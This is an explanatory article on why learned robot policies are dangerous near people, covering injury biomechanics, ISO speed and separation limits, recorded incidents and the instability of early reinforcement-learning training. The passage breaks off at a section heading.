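# Safety of learned robot policies near people, and why early-training instability matters

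## What does it mean for a robot to run a learned policy near people?

A learned robot policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error instead of hand-written rules. Traditionally, engineers programmed each motion of an industrial robot, and a fence kept people away from it. Robots with learned policies now work near people, folding laundry in homes and assembling boxes in factories, and some keep learning after they arrive. A learned policy tends to behave poorly and change quickly early in training, and again just after learning resumes. This early-training instability wastes some computing time in a simulator, but it is a hazard when the robot is next to a person.

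### State, action, reward and policy

A robot arm on a workbench might pass tools to a worker. Many times a second, its computer reads the cameras and joint angles, which describe the arm's situation, or state. The computer then issues an action, such as a small movement of the gripper towards the worker's hand. The policy is the rule that turns the state into the action. It is nearly always a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each possible action, so the same state can lead to slightly different movements.

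Cameras do not show everything. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, treat the sensor readings as the full state, which they acknowledge is a common simplification. For the tool-passing arm, the simplification fails whenever the worker's other hand is hidden behind the toolbox.

A reward is a number that arrives after each action and marks how well the task is going. The learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected total,

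J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm earns 1 when the worker has the tool and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. A handover 50 steps away is then worth about 0.61, and one 100 steps away about 0.37. The arithmetic favours haste, and it contains nothing about the worker's knuckles.

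Real systems often use rewards this simple. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier to detect when a task was complete and rewarded the robot only then, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements in some tasks. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a fleet of two-armed robots a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Designers can add a penalty for speed or for closeness to a person, but whether a robot can learn from such a penalty without first incurring it is a separate problem.

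### Three ways to obtain a policy

In imitation learning, a trainer steers the robot's arm through a few dozen handovers, and the network learns to predict the action the trainer took in each recorded state. The arm doesn't have to try anything unknown during this process. Later, however, a small error can put the arm in a state that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Amin and colleagues also point out that an imitator can at best match its demonstrations. Luo and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a set of assembly and handling tasks, using the same amount of human data for both. Imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, while reinforcement learning succeeded in 100% and took a little over half as long per attempt. This gap largely explains why companies want robots to practise.

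In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, collects rewards, and its policy shifts towards the actions that brought more of them. To find those actions, the robot has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes the learner does not yet know. Methods that train on real robots usually keep a second network beside the policy, called the critic. Given a state s and an action a, the critic estimates the total reward that will follow, written Q(s, a). The training program compares this estimate with the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next step, r + γQ(s′, a′), and adjusts the critic to shrink the difference. It then adjusts the policy towards the actions the critic scores highest. If the critic wrongly gives a high score to a fast lunge across the bench, the policy shifts towards lunging, and the robot may have to lunge before the estimate is corrected. Eder,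 Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that a robot learning from rewards and penalties has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, so it may break safety requirements while a human operator is present.

Vision-language-action models are networks trained on large collections of images and text, then adapted to control robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from the company Physical Intelligence, with about 5 billion parameters. The model takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction in plain words. A smaller network of 860 million parameters then uses the larger network's representation of the scene to produce an action chunk, a short run of future motion commands. The training data include demonstrations, videos of people, and robots' own attempts, even failed ones, with labels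 for speed, quality and mistakes.

With such a model, the worker at the bench could ask for the smaller spanner. But the arm carries out at least part of each chunk before the model plans again, and a model of this size takes time to run. The worker's hand keeps moving during that time. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) starts from the problem that the physical world keeps moving while the robot computes.

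### Four ways an unfinished policy meets people

Engineers often combine these approaches, starting a policy on demonstrations or in simulation and then improving it by reinforcement learning. Whether anyone is nearby depends on where each stage happens. According to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), most robot systems still do all their learning offline, in a simulator or on a fixed set of demonstrations. There seems to be no count of how often the alternatives occur, so any ranking relies on what researchers call normal or rare.

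Legged robots are normally trained in simulation and then moved to hardware. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey, found that recent reinforcement learning for humanoids relies mainly on simulated data. Simulation is also fast. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a four-legged robot crossed varied real terrain after less than 20 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card. The clumsy early phase of training happens in software, where it hurts nobody. The first minutes on hardware still carry risk, because simulated friction and contact never quite match the real thing, a mismatch that engineers call the sim-to-real gap. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) moved a walking policy straight from simulation to a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, and reached 2.0 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk.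 Their policy recovered from large disturbances better than the robot's built-in controller did, but nobody could be sure the transfer would work until the policy ran on the real robot.

**Learning from scratch on a real robot** is rare. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid learned a swinging motion from a random starting policy in 15 minutes while hanging by elastic ropes from a robot arm, which sometimes helped the swing and sometimes damped it. The humanoid is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kilograms, and the team chose it partly because it could train unattended without damaging itself or its surroundings. Hu and colleagues expect the method to work for full-sized humanoids, since industrial arms can lift up to 600 kilograms. Such an arm would itself be a serious hazard. More generally, As and colleagues expect learning from scratch on real hardware to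 be slow and highly unsafe.

**Fine-tuning on site.** Fine-tuning is further training of a policy that has already learned from other data or in simulation. It became a busy line of research in 2025 and 2026 because, as *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) states, pre-trained vision-language-action models still fall short of the reliability needed for real use. Amin and colleagues improved their model with practice on the robot, which then made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

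Wang and colleagues let 16 robots learn while they worked. Each training run lasted four hours and gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience, and the shared policy reached an average score of 95% over eight tasks. The tasks included slicing fruit and pouring hot water, so a bad action could injure someone. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays the Chinese robot maker's claim that robots on a pilot production line at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, learn new skills within tens of minutes. A policy can also get worse at the start of fine-tuning before it gets better, which is a problem if the robot is already deployed.

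Robots already in use routinely receive software updates. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) reports one from November 2026 that covers voice, dance and coordination between several humanoids. A new dance may come from a new policy or from a scripted motion, and the owner cannot tell which from the version number.

In research fleets, updates come much more often. Wang and colleagues' learner sends out a new policy every 50 training steps, and each robot picks up the latest version between attempts. Their published algorithm has no step that tests a new policy before the robots receive it. Amin and colleagues update in rounds. In each round, the robots collect data, the policy trains on it, and the new version goes back to the robots. Someone could check the new version between rounds, before it runs near a person.

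In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pool their attempts, and different robots may run different versions of the policy at the same time. A worker who walks from one station to the next may therefore encounter a robot that behaves slightly differently. A policy can also change its behaviour without an update. The model in *VLRLA* (2026) keeps its parameters fixed but takes its own recent attempts and rewards as input, and acts differently as they accumulate. A safety procedure that starts only when the parameters change would miss these changes in behaviour.

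### Who is within reach

Some people are near a learning robot because it is learning. The clearest case is the trainer who resets the scene, putting the spanner back and returning the arm to its starting position. In experiments by As and colleagues, a person reset the scene after every attempt. One of their robots was a remote-controlled race car whose attempts lasted 250 steps at 60 steps a second, or a little over four seconds. Operators in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also reset the scenes, and they marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Trainers therefore reach into the workspace repeatedly, including in the period when the policy is least settled. The robot should be still between attempts, but the trainer's safety then depends on whatever holds it still.

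A second person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Luo and colleagues gave this operator a 3D mouse that overrides the policy, and the operator used it often at first and less as the policy improved. As another safeguard, they built the low-level controller to tolerate random actions. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses human interventions. It keeps the original policy frozen, has the robot learn only a correction to it, and uses the timing of those interventions to compute the reward.

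*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, distinguishes systems in which a person decides when to step in from systems in which a learned monitor signals for help. With a monitor, the operator doesn't have to watch constantly, but the signal has to come early enough to prevent the failure. An operator using a mouse can sit out of the arm's range, but the people who depend on that operator's reactions may be within it.

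The co-worker is there to do a job, such as taking the spanner in the tool-passing example. On a flexible production line, the co-worker may also teach the robot. Eder and colleagues worried about this case in particular. In the safety assessment they describe, experts examine a finished task in advance, whereas a robot that learns on the spot leaves both the task and the training to the operator whose safety is at stake.

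Bystanders have no part in the task and may not know that the robot is learning anything. Their number is growing. In a December 2025 release about its 5,000th humanoid, AgiBot listed reception, exhibitions and commercial performances among the places where its robots work, alongside factories and logistics. Even if those robots do not learn in front of visitors, an updated policy could run near visitors on its first day of use.

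### Coexistence, cooperation and intended contact

Eder and colleagues note that a fence makes the safety argument easy, because showing that the fence works is usually simpler than showing that the robot is safe. Without a fence, the argument depends on what the person and the robot are doing together.

In coexistence, a robot and a person share a space but have separate jobs, and the robot must keep clear of the person. In cooperation, they share a task. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) lists the main forms of cooperation as joint assembly, joint handling of objects, handovers and collaborative manufacturing. It also reports that some learned handover policies adapt poorly to new positions. A worker who reaches from the other side of the bench could therefore encounter untested behaviour.

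The third kind is intended contact, where the robot's task involves touching the person. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) use massage as an example in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*. Their survey covers tasks that need sustained, changing contact, where motion and force cannot be separated. If a controller commands a position even slightly inside a stiff surface, the robot presses on it with a large force, so limiting position alone does not protect the person. Safety also requires limits on force and on how fast it rises.

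The tool-passing arm moves between these kinds of interaction in a single delivery. While it fetches the spanner, it only coexists with the worker, and a rule that stops it whenever a hand comes within 20 centimetres would be sensible, but the same rule would make the handover impossible. During the handover, the arm and the worker both grip the spanner for a moment, and any force the arm applies passes through it into the worker's hand. A safety filter, a component between the policy and the motors that blocks or changes unsafe actions, would need a different limit for each part of the delivery and a reliable way to tell which part the arm is in. It cannot rely on the policy for that information without checking it, especially in the policy's first hour of learning.

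## How does a badly controlled movement injure someone?

A moving arm injures a person through the force and energy it passes into the body. These depend mainly on the arm's speed towards the person, the mass moving with it and the stiffness of the contact. The purpose of the movement makes no difference, so an arm delivering a spanner and an arm exploring at random do the same damage if they hit a hand at the same speed and in the same posture.

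Training on a useful task can teach a policy to press too hard. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated arm to pick a small object out of a person's palm. When the reward counted only reaching the object, the trained policy pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons in 52% of attempts. That force is roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, and the paper chose it as the threshold of discomfort. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut the figure to 13%, and further terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand brought it to 0.2%. The simulated hand was a flat plate, and the percentages come from finished policies, so they do not describe early training.

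### Impact and clamping

In an impact, the force rises quickly, peaks and falls as the body part moves back. In clamping, the body part is trapped against something, such as the bench, and cannot move back. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* distinguishes clamping from impact by its force, which builds slowly and then stays constant once the robot has stopped. A controlled stop, the usual fail-safe action, therefore prevents a clamp from getting worse but does not free the body part.

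Clamping also injures at lower speeds than an impact the body can move away from. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) compared impacts on pig specimens that were free to move, used as stand-ins for the human hand, with earlier tests on pinned specimens. Speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above easily cut the skin of the pinned specimens, while injuring the free specimens took more than double the mass and speed. Pig tissue differs from human tissue, so the comparison between the two conditions is more useful than the exact speeds. According to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in US incidents with stationary robots, and pinching is among the most frequently reported causes.

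### A speed limit from a spring

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, set out how industrial robots may share space with workers. Two of its methods let the robot keep moving by itself near a person. Power and force limiting allows only gentle contact, while speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before contact. The revised industrial robot standard absorbed the specification, as described in The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The specification's contact limits moved unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

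Those limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on 100 healthy adults' bodies and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The specification uses such measurements to set a maximum force for each body region. It allows twice that force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. A robot that exceeds a limit will probably cause pain before injury.

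To turn a force into a speed, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass m_R, the share of its mass that takes part in the blow, and approaches at speed v. The body part has effective mass m_H and is at rest, and the spring, of stiffness k, stands for the soft tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is

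v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The kinetic energy lost by then is in the spring:

½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)v*² = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal at the largest permitted force gives the speed limit:

F_max²/(2k) = ½μv_max², so v_max = F_max / √(μk).

This limit does not depend on what happens after the peak. Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026), in *Torque-sensorless control*, a paper on a gearbox for robots that work near people, describe the specification's model as a worst case in which the collision is fully inelastic, with no rebound. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, argue that the tissue has already taken its greatest load before any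 rebound could begin. Both interpretations give the same formula.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the sustained force limit, stiffness and effective mass for each body region. For the hand, these are 140 newtons, 75 newtons per millimetre and 0.6 kilograms. Under the specification's simple rule, the robot's effective mass is the mass of whatever it carries plus half the mass of its moving parts. For a Franka Panda, a common research arm, that is 5.545 kilograms with an empty gripper.

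The reduced mass of the arm and the hand is then 0.54 kilograms. The force limit for a brief contact is 280 newtons, so the tissue can store up to 280²/(2 × 75,000) = 0.52 joules within the limit, and the arm can move at up to 1.39 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit but is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, so it can store more energy, 1.57 joules. However, its effective mass is 40 kilograms, so it hardly moves out of the way. This raises the reduced mass to 4.87 kilograms and lowers the speed limit to 0.80 metres per second.

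If the hand is pinned to the bench, it cannot move away, so the model treats its mass as infinite and μ becomes the arm's 5.545 kilograms. The lower force limit for sustained contact also applies.

| Body region | Speed limit, brief contact, free to move | Speed limit, pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A free hand tolerates a faster blow than the chest does, but a pinned hand tolerates only a slower one. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because, for sustained contact, it lowers the permitted force but keeps the ordinary mass of the hand in the formula. This gives a speed of 0.69 metres per second, over three times the pinned limit. Their speeds for the hand and chest are somewhat higher than those in the table, perhaps because they start from pressure limits, but their speeds for the face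 match the table.

It seems unwise to rely on a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second alone where a hand could be trapped, although a single limit for every situation would be simpler. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 included a reduced-speed mode, in which any contact below that speed counts as safe. For this arm, however, the spring model gives lower limits for a pinned hand and for a face, pinned or not. The pinned pig specimens also had cuts at 0.25 metres per second and above.

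Contact area also matters, because the pain limits include pressures. The permitted force is pressure times area, so halving the area halves the permitted speed. An arm that is safe with a rounded gripper may be unsafe when it holds a screwdriver. The robot's posture matters too, because its effective mass depends on its joint positions and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's simple rule is usually too cautious but underestimates the mass in some postures.

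These limits depend on which part of the body the robot might hit and whether that part can move back. A designer who doesn't know this has to assume that the robot might pin someone's face. For the Franka arm, that means a speed limit of 0.10 metres per second, less than a tenth of the speed permitted for a hand that is free to move.

### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring measures the gap between the robot and the person, and slows or stops the robot when the gap becomes too small. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms of the protective distance. With constant speeds for the person and for the robot before it brakes, it is

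S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The person walks at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r during the reaction time and then travels the braking distance B. The margin C covers how far a hand can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it. The last two terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

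In their example, the robot moves at 2.5 metres per second, the person approaches at 1.6, and the braking distance is 72 millimetres. They leave out the margins and arrive at 2.922 metres, which implies half a second each for reacting and stopping:

1.6 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 2.5 × 0.5 + 0.072 = 2.922 metres.

The person's walk makes up more than half of this total, and the braking distance almost none. But the stopping time and braking distance are inconsistent. An arm that braked evenly from 2.5 metres per second in 72 millimetres would stop in about 0.06 seconds, which would cut the total to 2.2 metres. If it needed half a second, it would travel about 0.63 metres while braking, and the total would be 3.5 metres. A designer has to measure both figures on the actual robot with its working load.

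All of these distances are too long for a worker at the same bench, and a handover allows no gap. Some systems therefore combine the two methods. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), when a person comes within 0.73 metres, the arm slows to a speed chosen for contact with the chest, and it stops at 0.60 metres.

### When the policy reverses or jerks

The term v_r T_r is accurate only if the robot keeps its current speed while the safety system reacts. An engineer can check this for a scripted motion by reading the script, but a policy in early training might accelerate the robot at any moment.

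Suppose an arm approaches a worker at 0.5 metres per second while the worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm at 5 metres per second squared. The formula gives a protective distance of about 0.40 metres. Now suppose that, just after the sensor reading, the policy accelerates the arm at 10 metres per second squared. The arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second when the brakes engage, so its braking distance is nine times as long and braking takes three times as long. Because the worker keeps walking while the arm brakes, the distance needed rises to about 0.97 metres.

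Reversals cause a similar error. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* computes the distance from the speeds and directions at the moment of observation, and counts only the robot's speed towards the person. If the arm is moving away, the required gap may be little more than the distance the person covers by walking. If the policy then swings the arm back, the gap is already too small. A cautious system would assume that the arm could move towards the person as fast as its motors allow, whatever it is doing now. The required gap would then no longer depend on the policy, but the robot would stop much more often.

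Under power and force limiting, the speed limit applies at the instant of contact, so a low average speed doesn't help if the arm can speed up suddenly in the last few centimetres. An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second and accelerating at 10 metres per second squared passes the pinned-hand limit in 2 milliseconds, so something other than the policy has to hold the speed down before contact.

The spring model also assumes that the arm is coasting. If the policy keeps commanding the arm forwards, the motors add energy during the collision. If an arm hits a pinned hand at the permitted 0.22 metres per second and keeps pushing with 50 newtons, the force reaches its limit when the tissue has compressed by 1.9 millimetres. By then, the motors have added about 0.09 joules to the permitted 0.13 joules, so the hand compresses further and the force exceeds the limit.

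Even a trained policy can issue commands that change too rapidly. Mulkana and colleagues had to filter out jitter at 100 to 200 cycles per second before sending their policy's commands to a real arm. Zanella and colleagues note that a cap on total energy is not enough, because a robot that releases a permitted amount of energy very quickly can still move suddenly and dangerously. Workers who have watched an arm repeat the same path know where not to stand, but they lose that protection when the policy changes.

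### Injuries on record

The following events show how severe the injuries can be. None of them involved a robot in training, and they don't indicate how often a learning robot would hurt someone.

The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, carries summaries of investigations by the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA. One summary, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, describes a 63-year-old worker who had adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell in March 2018 and wanted to check the repair. The worker watched the robots run through two cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The arm came down on the worker's head and clamped it against a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place, where the tip of a probe pierced the skull. In another, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker entered a machine in February 2019 to find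 a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door. The arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines.

Humanoid robots have injured spectators. In June 2026, The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) reported on a video of a robot, apparently a Unitree G1, striking a young boy in the stomach with a roundhouse kick during a show. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and reports that the boy was not seriously injured. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid performing martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth.

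The speed of the kicks is unknown. Under the spring model, for example, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second would transfer about 5.6 joules to an adult's abdomen, more than twice the 2.4 joules the specification allows for brief contact there. A child's limit is probably lower, but the Mainz study tested only adults. ISO 10218-2:2025 would not have applied to either show because its scope excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

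## Why is a learned controller erratic early in training?

A policy trained from scratch at first accelerates and reverses without warning, because almost everything that determines its actions is still random. Soft actor-critic is a good example, and RLinf's documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) Algorithm* lists it among the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used it to teach a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk without first training in simulation. Learning took about two hours and 160,000 steps. They warn that an untrained policy can lose its balance, and that too many falls eventually damage the robot.

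### Where the randomness enters

The algorithm keeps a policy network, two critics and a store of past experience. At each step, the robot carries out an action drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, and the program stores the result. The program then picks a batch of 256 stored steps and uses them to adjust all the networks. Leaving out the discount factor, the quantity it tries to maximise is

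E[Σ (r_t + αH(π(·|s_t)))],

where H is the entropy, which measures how random the policy's choice is in state s_t, and the temperature α sets how much that randomness counts. The objective therefore rewards unpredictable behaviour as well as success. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this speeds up learning and makes the finished policy more robust.

Before training, the networks' weights are random numbers, so the first policy turns sensor readings into arbitrary movements. A function called tanh keeps each output between −1 and 1. On the legged robot in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020), the controller multiplies each output by the joint's range to get a target position, so an untrained policy commands arbitrary postures, which may put a joint at the far end of its travel.

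Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much harm the random weights do by themselves. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with a different algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for collisions. One training run accidentally saved only its starting network, and they tested it with the exploration noise switched off. Its collision cost averaged 308 per attempt, compared with 27 and 16 for two trained policies from the same set-up, although it drove only about twice as far. This result comes from a single network, on a track where no policy completed the first stage. Training also doesn't reduce collisions unless it takes them into account. Policies trained for reward alone on the same track ended with an average cost of 342.

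Some programs add random actions on purpose. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, the guide to one public implementation, describes an opening phase that ignores the policy and picks every action uniformly at random from the valid ones. By default this phase lasts 10,000 steps, which would take about seven and a half minutes at the Minitaur's average rate of about 22 steps a second. Two uniform picks are on average a third of the range apart, so a joint with 180 degrees of travel would receive a new target every 45 milliseconds, on average about 60 degrees from the last. To keep up, it would have to turn at more than 1,300 degrees per second. A motor that can't turn that fast pulls hard towards one target, then towards another before reaching the first.

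When the policy takes over, each action still contains a fresh random draw:

a_t = f(s_t, ε_t),

where the noise ε_t is independent of the noise one step earlier. A joint can therefore get a push forwards and then a push back while the robot's situation has hardly changed. This noise also lasts beyond the early phase. The algorithm adjusts α to keep the average entropy near a target, and in their simulated tasks Haarnoja and colleagues set the target at minus the number of action dimensions. For one joint, that is as much randomness as picking evenly from 18% of its range. On the 180-degree joint, this means a band 33 degrees wide and an average jump of 11 degrees from one target to the next. The Minitaur's reward included a penalty for large angular accelerations, but such a penalty can change the policy only after the robot has jerked.

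The critics, whose scores steer the policy, also start with random weights. In soft actor-critic, training pulls each critic's estimate towards

r + γ[min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π],

where the terms in the brackets refer to the next state and action. Only r comes from the world. If the tool-passing arm earns a reward only when the worker has the spanner, the first successful handover corrects the estimate for the final step, and the correction then has to work its way back through all the earlier ones. Until it does, the policy is following errors.

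The policy also tends to follow the critic's errors that make an action look better than it is. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and a critic's error on each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. There is a 94% chance that the critic overrates at least one action, and the policy moves towards that action. Haarnoja and colleagues reduce this bias by training two critics and using the lower score. If the two critics' errors are independent, the chance in this example falls only to 68%.

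Finally, the policy can change a lot on little evidence. When the random phase ends, the store holds 10,000 of a possible million steps, and every further step brings another update. Adam, the optimiser that Haarnoja and colleagues use, scales each weight change by the recent size of the training signal, so the first change is equally large whether the evidence is weak or strong. Tetteh and Fleming's records show the same effect on the weight of their collision penalty. In the first 20,000 steps, one run exceeded the collision limit by 45 and another by 150, yet the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. A changed policy then takes the robot into different situations, which changes the data it collects next.

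### Why some runs never recover

Bad starting weights did not explain why some runs failed altogether in tests of a related algorithm, which controls simulated bodies from camera images. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) compared pairs of runs that started with identical weights and identical initial experience, while everything else varied. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. Starting with a trained image-processing network did not remove the variation either.

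In the failed runs, the policy's outputs had stuck close to −1 or 1, where the tanh function is nearly flat. An input of 3 gives an output of 0.995, and the slope there is about a hundredth of the slope at zero. The training signal is scaled by this slope, so the policy hardly changes. All the runs seemed to start this way, and most recovered. On a real robot, outputs like these would send each joint close to its largest command, and in a failed run they would keep doing so.

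Soft actor-critic may be less prone to this problem because its entropy term discourages outputs that always stay at the limit. Bjorck and colleagues tested only one algorithm and caution that the best remedy probably depends on the algorithm.

### Three kinds of variation

"Erratic" can refer to several kinds of variation. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation across time within a training run, variation across runs, and variation across repeated trials of a finished policy. A worker who stays beside the tool-passing arm while it trains is exposed to the first kind, since the arm's behaviour may change from minute to minute. Variation across runs means that two factories that train identical arms with the same recipe may get different policies. Even with a finished arm, a worker who takes a hundred spanners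 from it may find that the ninetieth handover is unlike the others.

For each kind, Chan and colleagues measure both the spread and the worst tail. Their measure of spread is the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the worst tail they use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score that marks off the lowest fraction α of outcomes. With α at 0.1, CVaR is the average of the worst tenth.

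| Variation | Spread | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|
| Across time in one run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations, within a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Across runs | Interquartile range of the runs' smoothed scores at the same point in training | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across trials of a finished policy | Interquartile range of the trial scores | CVaR of the trial scores |

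Within a run, the measures use changes in score instead of the scores themselves, so that steady improvement does not count as instability. The drawdown is the current score minus the best score so far, and it also catches a slow decline made up of many small drops. All of these measures use reward, where low values are bad. Contact force and collision cost require examining the upper tail instead, because high values are the dangerous ones.

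Suppose a company trains ten robots with each of two recipes. Recipe A gives final scores of 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84. Recipe B gives 2, 87, 88, 88, 88, 89, 89, 89, 90 and 90.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Median | 80 | 88.5 |
| Interquartile range | 3.5 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 76 | 2 |

The means are equal. Recipe B looks better on the median, and also on the spread, because the interquartile range leaves out the extremes. Only the worst-tail measure reflects the robot that scored 2, which matters because someone will be working next to that robot.

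Real algorithms show a similar mismatch. Chan and colleagues tested five of them on simulated control tasks, training each algorithm 30 times on each task. Soft actor-critic and TD3 had the best median reward, and soft actor-critic was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. But after training, both did relatively poorly on every reliability measure, so their finished policies varied more from trial to trial than one would expect from their medians.

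Haarnoja and colleagues called soft actor-critic very stable across random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator, but their comparison used five seeds per task. If one run in ten fails, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time, so Chan and colleagues' 30 runs are better evidence about rare failures.

### The same recipe with different results

Early evidence came from video games. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and had every finished policy play 100 games. On Breakout, one algorithm averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, but its individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. If the standard error comes from all 1,000 games, single games typically differed from the mean by about 100 points. On Q*bert, another algorithm's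 scores formed two peaks, and its mean of 2,425 fell between them, among its least common scores.

Bjorck and colleagues' walking task has the same pattern across training runs. The mean final score of 40 runs was 769, with a standard deviation of 350. Several runs had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never did. If the successful runs ended near 960, as runs of the repaired algorithm did, these figures would fit about nine failures scoring around 130, with hardly any run near the mean. They chose this task as one of five with high variance, so it overstates the problem for an average task.

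Much of the variation was avoidable. The walking score rose to 964 and its standard deviation fell to 6 after three changes: scaling the features in the networks' last hidden layer to a fixed length, penalising very large outputs and adding some early training for the image features. With further changes for tasks with rare rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell by more than a factor of three. Other sensible precautions failed on the walking task. Making the final layers' starting weights 100 times smaller cut the average score to 386 and left a standard deviation of 444, and increasing the learning rate gradually from zero did not help either.

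These experiments measured reward. Tetteh and Fleming's study, from September 2026, also recorded safety costs. It compared five pairs of identically configured training runs on a simulated race track with barriers. In four pairs, the two runs' collision costs differed more than twofold in at least one block of 20,000 steps. A full run has 50 blocks, so a single large gap is not very surprising.

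Their repeats on a harder track are more informative because the comparison uses averages over the last ten blocks. Two runs with the same settings and seed ended with costs of 32.6 and 12.1, against a limit of 25. For the other four seeds, the repeats differed by less than 6.

Fifteen policies trained with the same configuration in a driving simulator with dense traffic had catastrophe rates ranging from 0% to 48% of test drives. A drive counted as a catastrophe if its collision cost was more than four times the limit. For the four seeds used in both the original and repeat runs, the catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 percentage points between the two sets. That is nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement reported for the new method in the same traffic. The seed did not fix the traffic during training, which may explain part of the difference.

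None of these simulations included a person, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often an arm would hit a worker. But they are good evidence that a safety test of one trained policy may not apply to another trained the same way.

### What an average learning curve hides

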